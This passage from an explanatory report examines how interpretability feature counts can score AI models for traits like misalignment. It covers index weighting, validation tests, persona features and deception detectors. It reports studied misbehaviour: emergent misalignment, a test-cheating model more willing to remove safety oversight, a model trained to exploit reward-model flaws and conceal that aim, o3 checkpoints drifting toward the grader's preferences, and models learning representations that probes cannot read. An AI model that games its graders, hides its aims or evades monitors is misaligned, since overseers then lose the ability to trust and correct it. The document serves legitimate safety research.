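Giving every indicator equal points gives more weight to topics with more indicators. The index has 12 indicators for how companies acquire data and 3 for how they process it, so acquisition counts four times as much. Influence on the ranking also depends on how much scores vary between companies. Indicators about the model itself account for 30 of the 100 points, but scores on them varied less than scores on the other two groups, with a standard deviation of 6.2 against 9.9 and 8.8. They therefore probably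 affect the ranking less than their share of the points suggests. An indicator that every company satisfies, such as publishing terms of use, doesn't affect the ranking at all.

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), acknowledges that choosing, weighting and grading indicators all require simplifying decisions. Soon after its release, EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, objected that giving every indicator equal points favors things that companies can easily do on paper. By the critics' count, releasing a model's weights and training data, which they consider the most fundamental forms of transparency, earned only 3 of the 100 points. They also identified more than ten questions that make no sense for a research model released under a permissive license, such as how many people its use affects. The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z, one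 of the models that the index scored, or belonged to institutions involved in it, but their point about the score for releasing weights doesn't depend on that. In the 2025 edition, releasing a model's weights is still worth one point, the same as disclosing an organizational chart.

Grading adds further uncertainty. Two people scored every indicator separately, disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions (about 11 per company), and settled their disagreements by discussion. After companies responded to their initial results, scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. A small difference, such as Google's 41 against Amazon's 39, could easily depend on a few scoring decisions.

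Comparisons over time are even harder. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but 55 of the indicators were new, 36 had changed and only 9 were the same. The companies and the method of collecting information had also changed. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these possible causes, and point out that seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in 2025. A feature score would have the same problem after a change of dictionary, but it would be easier to solve because the evaluator can keep the old responses and score them again with the new dictionary.

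*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, includes robustness checks like those described above. Changing the weights of the two heaviest categories, normally 20 percent each, by 5 percentage points left the rankings almost the same, with correlations above 0.99. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean gave a correlation of 0.982 and moved countries by an average of 1.13 places. The paper concludes that small differences between countries ranked next to each other may be noise. These checks are good practice, but the changes in weights were small, and varying one choice at a time can't detect interactions like the one between dictionary and threshold. Even when the correlation is close to 1, the two models that readers care about most can swap places.

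### What a published feature score should disclose

- The definition of the trait, its parts, and any part that has no reliable feature.
- The reader model, layer, dictionary, seed and firing threshold.
- The full list of features with their labels, the rule that selected them, and whether the evaluator fixed the list before seeing any rankings.
- The error rates of the features on each model's responses.
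- The prompts, system prompts and number of responses, and the treatment of long, blocked or missing answers.
- The reference points, the weights, who chose them and why, and the formula that combines the categories.
- The score for each category, with any catastrophic harm reported separately.
- A range of ranks for each model, the options behind it, and the choice that affects the ranking most.
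- The saved responses and the code, so that others can recompute the score with different choices.

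## Whether feature counts agree with observed behavior

A stable ranking can still be wrong if the features don't track what the models do, so an evaluator has to compare the counts with behavior.

### Four tests for a feature tally

The most direct test is to compare feature counts with ratings of the same responses by people or a well-tested judge model. The comparison has to be made for each response, because averages can match even when individual responses don't. Suppose two models flatter in 30 and 10 percent of their responses, and flattery features fire in 30 and 10 percent. If the features mostly fire in responses that don't flatter, they are tracking something else, such as length, and the percentages could easily differ for a third model.

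Ratings have errors too, so we shouldn't expect a feature count to agree with a judge model much better than people do. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which two people agreed with a judge model 91 and 93 percent of the time on whether a response was misaligned. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 and 0.75.

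A tally should also rank models correctly when researchers have trained them to show a trait at known strengths, for example by making 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the training answers bad. The researchers still have to measure how each model behaves, because the share of bad training answers isn't a measure of how much bad behavior results.

A behavior's feature count should not change with unrelated traits. If training a model to be sarcastic raises its count of deception features, those features aren't specific to deception. The count should also predict behavior on new prompts, with the features and the threshold fixed in advance.

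### A comparison with a simpler method

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested whether hypotheses about how two models differ held on new prompts. They gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts and generated hypotheses from the responses with two methods. The first was the reader-model method of Jiang and colleagues with a few changes, including showing the reader the prompt as well as the response, because "yes, do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. In the second, simpler method, a language model described the differences between each pair of responses, and a program grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read responses to 500 new prompts and decided which model, if either, fitted each hypothesis better.

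| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the predicted model shows the behavior more, when either does | Above 87% for both methods on two fine-tuned models; 63.4% (language model) and 72.3% (features) on two Gemini versions |
| Frequency | Share of new prompts on which the judge sees a difference | Similar overall; on one model 48.4% (language model) and 61.4% (features), from a small sample |
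| Interestingness | Average rating by three language models, from 1 to 5 | Between 1.8 and 2.7 for both |
| Abstraction | Rating from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (general behavior) | 3.8 to 4.3 (language model), 2.4 to 3.5 (features) |
| Acceptance rate | Share of hypotheses the judge confirms on the original responses | Usually higher for the language model |

Earlier work had combined the top two measures into one number, the difference between the models' rates. With frequency $f$ and accuracy $acc$, that difference is

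$$f \cdot (2\,acc - 1)$$

A behavior that appears on 10 percent of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. A behavior that appears on every prompt but matches the prediction only 55 percent of the time gets the same score, although the rarer behavior may well matter more for safety.

One fine-tuned model was a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, and both methods found that it gives harmful advice. The language-model method's version of this hypothesis was 100 percent accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4 percent). Only the language-model method detected that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. That change alone could easily have made the dangerous model look safer in a raw count.

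The other was a version of Gemma 2 9B that assumes its user is a woman, and neither method detected this. The model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. Even on those, fewer than 7 percent of responses assumed a female user, a rate no higher than the original model's, so a tally on the same prompts would have had almost nothing to count.

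Both methods found that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite uses more tables, which appeared in the feature method's results as more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the feature method explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with equations had risen from 5.2 to 11.1 percent.

### What features add when a judge checks them

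If a judge assigns the final score, features mainly reduce the number of tokens the search uses, as Jiang and colleagues showed, and pick up small details of format. They don't make the score more valid, because it still depends on the judge's assessment.

Features would improve the score itself only if they caught something that the judge misses. Judges do miss things. Kempf and colleagues' judge decided that one travel article assumed a female reader because it recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and that another article with the same phrase did not. To test whether features help, an evaluator could collect human ratings $H$ of a sample of responses and fit

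$$\ln\frac{P(H=1)}{1-P(H=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 J + \beta_2 T$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict and $T$ is the response's feature count. If $\beta_2$ is clearly above zero on new prompts, and for every model, the features carry extra information. Suppose people find harm in 6 percent of the responses that the judge passed but the features flagged, and in 1 percent of those that neither flagged (invented numbers). The features would then be a good way to choose which responses people should read again. Kempf and colleagues did not run this kind of test, so their results leave open whether features have that use.

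### Features that separate misaligned models from controls

Features of a model's own activations are more likely to add information, since they don't depend only on the text. The best-known evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated topics.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this with a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on correct or incorrect answers in nine domains and measured each feature's average value on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned behavior. They kept the 1,000 features whose averages had risen most in the misaligned copies and tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature's direction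 to the model's activations.

Ten features remained after this test. Adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned copies behave better. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the controls.

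Perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are 2.1 million features to choose from. If values were random, a given feature would have a 1 in 48,620 chance of being higher in all nine of one group than in all nine of the other, so about 43 features would separate the groups by chance. Chance is still a poor explanation here, given the steering results and the fact that the feature also rose in models the researchers had not used to rank it, including copies trained on more subtly wrong advice.

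Wang and colleagues also ran something close to the known-strengths test by varying the share of bad answers in the training data. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent for health advice and at 75 percent for code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the judged misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests and scored 0 percent for misalignment, though the increase was smaller than in the broadly misaligned copies. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight. The feature may therefore be an early warning of problems that the main test does not detect.

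A misalignment feature can also rise without much misaligned behavior. Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models, then trained each model on the 1,000 web documents that most strongly activated one of its misalignment features. The feature rose in 21 of 23 cases. But in follow-up tests of three features, training on such human-written documents did not make the models coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate, with cleaned-up documents, was 4.6 percent, in a model that was incoherent 32 percent of the time. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration raised misalignment to as much as 10.4 percent, with little incoherence. An evaluator who looked only at the features would have expected misalignment from both kinds of training.

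### Why a few tested features outweigh a long count

Most features that change when a model becomes misaligned have no obvious connection to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues examined the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most for each training topic, and most concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. They picked 126 promising candidates across the four models by reading labels, but only 25 caused misalignment when added, so a count of all 126 would include 101 features with no demonstrated effect.

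Selecting features by label still helped. In the three models where the researchers tested both groups, the best coherent misalignment rate averaged 2.2 to 4.6 percent for features selected by label and at most 0.2 percent for features drawn at random from the same lists. How much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered the model, so weighting a count by the size of the change would not help.

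A feature can be a good sign of a behavior without causing it, just as a rash can be a reliable sign of measles. But a feature can distinguish a handful of models because they differ in training topic or style, and it may then fail to track the behavior in the next model. A successful steering test shows that the feature can produce the behavior in the model tested, which makes the feature more likely to track the behavior in other models too.

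Steering can show that a feature affects a behavior, but not how much of that behavior an ordinary feature value indicates. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature that responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode raised misalignment to 62 percent at a suitable strength, compared with 35 percent from harmful training. The evidence also applies only to the steered model. Steering a reader model would show how the reader behaves, not how the models that wrote the text behave.

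A more selective method looks for features that contributed to a particular response. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate the contribution of feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt as

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's loss on the response. The estimate is large only if the feature is unusually active and pushes the model toward that response. The researchers compared misaligned and acceptable responses to the same prompts. The 100 features whose contributions differed most included more that could steer the model than the 100 whose activations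 differed most.

The same work shows a problem with requiring a count to ignore unrelated traits. In another model, which endorses users' beliefs when it shouldn't, the feature that contributed most was the same one as in the misaligned model. This feature responds to heated political argument, and adding it increased misalignment by 53 percent and unwarranted endorsement by 40 percent. A high count for it would not show which of the two problems a model has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that earlier studies of activations had also found persona and style entangled, and it treats comparison with matched random directions as mandatory.

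Counting only harmful features also misses the loss of helpful ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, used the same approach to study the features whose activation had fallen most after training on bad advice. Many of those that best restored good behavior concern answering questions and giving advice. Adding back the feature that had fallen most brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. Removing such features from the original model often had little effect, so although they seem to protect against misalignment, losing them does not seem to be enough to cause it.

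That feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, so a count taken only over the words of the response would miss its strongest activity. Swain and Dutta (2026) argue in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that features that stay inactive can also matter for safety.

### Detecting concealment and lies

Whether a feature count shows a difference can depend on where the features are measured. A small 2026 experiment used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The experimenter took 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, with one response in each pair concealing the aim and the other confessing it. Of 65,536 features, 43 were more active in the concealing responses after a strict correction for the number of features tested.

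The signal disappeared when the experimenter averaged over the whole conversation instead of the final response. A likely reason is that the text shared by both versions diluted it. If a 100-token response follows 900 shared tokens, a difference of 1.0 in a feature's average over the response shrinks to 0.1 over the conversation. The shared text also adds variation between conversations. Comparing within each pair would largely cancel that variation, but the published code treated the two sets of responses as independent.

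Two of the features respond to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" and to compliments on the user's question, which an honest model might use just as often. When the experimenter ran the same responses through the original Llama model, the difference for one feature was about half as large as in the trained copy, and for another it was larger. A reader model could therefore have picked up part of the signal from wording alone. A third feature showed a difference only in the trained copy. Nobody steered with these features, and the pairs came from released training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the features would detect concealment in new conversations.

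In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether simple classifiers trained to detect deception in Gemma 2 27B also work on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. The classifiers used either the model's original activations ("dense") or the values of 131,072 features ("sparse"). The table shows the results of logistic regression on four new kinds of lies. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

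| Type of lie | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity in a persuasion game | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.48 |

On average, neither kind of detector was better than guessing, though dense activations did slightly better than sparse ones. For denials of hazardous knowledge, both tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive. The activations do seem to contain information about the lies. The researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive and trained classifiers on its activations at that point, using half of each test set. The average score on the other half was about 0.77 for both dense and sparse activations. These classifiers learned a weight for every feature from labeled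 examples. A count that weights all features equally uses less information, so it would probably do no better.

### Test models that are too easy to tell apart

Testing a tally on specially trained models can make it look better than it is. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with narrow extra training, such as on false facts about baking or bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the model's activations made it write text much like its extra training data.

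An agent based on GPT-5 then used the results to try to work out what each model had learned. With the results and five test prompts, it identified the general topic or aim for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 test prompts. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no such trace.

A tally might therefore order a set of test models correctly because it detects the topic of their training, and then fail on commercial models, whose training covers thousands of topics. Control models trained on good answers about the same topic help to rule this out, and both Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues used them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also helps. One unrelated text for every ten training texts made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agent largely failed.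 In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the mixture also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to create, so researchers who use this method need to check that the test model still shows the trait.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehavior was, had prompts that triggered it, and compared models before and after brief training.

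### When developers train against the score

A valid score can stop being valid once developers try to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a model flatters in 20 percent of its responses, and the features detect 90 percent of that flattery with no false alarms, giving a score of 18 percent. Developers can bring the score down to 9 percent by halving the flattery, or by changing how the model words it so that the features detect only 45 percent of it. The change of wording may be easier for the model to learn.

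Experiments on this have had mixed results. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) sampled five answers from Gemma 3 1B for each prompt and trained the model to prefer the answer with the lowest toxicity score to the one with the highest. The score came from a text classifier, one probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) or ten probes. Afterwards they checked how well other probes could still detect toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

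| Source of the training score | Toxic responses (23% before) | Probes kept out of training | Probes trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Wehner and Fritz found that training against probes reduced toxicity, and the probes still worked as detectors afterward. Training with a text classifier, which does not use activations, damaged the probes most. If that result holds, an evaluator would have to revalidate an internal detector after any safety training, including training that did not target the detector. But Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once, and with 100 test prompts, the difference between 11 and 15 percent toxic responses could easily be chance. When they instead added the probe's output directly to the training objective, the probes used in training lost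 a little accuracy, and newly trained probes recovered most of it.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* also reports an encouraging result. Probes still worked as monitors after the company used them as a reward to reduce false statements. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, however, reports a failure in robotics. A program chose among a robot model's possible actions by how strongly they activated features associated with success. The chosen actions had much higher feature scores, but the robot completed only one of four tasks, the same as with random choices, while the unmodified model completed all four. Four tasks are very few, but the failure is informative because the features had passed several checks as diagnostic tools before anyone tried to maximize them.

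How developers use the detector probably matters. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay that defends such research, expresses more concern about repeatedly retraining the detector during training, since this could teach a model to represent things in ways no probe can read. If the detector stays frozen, developers can probably train a new one afterwards. Models may also learn to optimize for the score itself. Researchers at OpenAI tested checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of o3 in cases where the grader favored one coding style and the developers or users wanted the opposite. Later checkpoints chose the grader's style more often than earlier ones did.

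These findings conflict with the advice to publish the full list of features. A public list lets others check the score, but it also gives developers a precise target. An evaluator could publish one list and keep a second private, drawn from a dictionary trained with a different random seed. The evaluator could also collect new human ratings for each major release. If a model's public count drops while the private count and the human ratings stay the same, its developers have probably improved the score more than the behavior.
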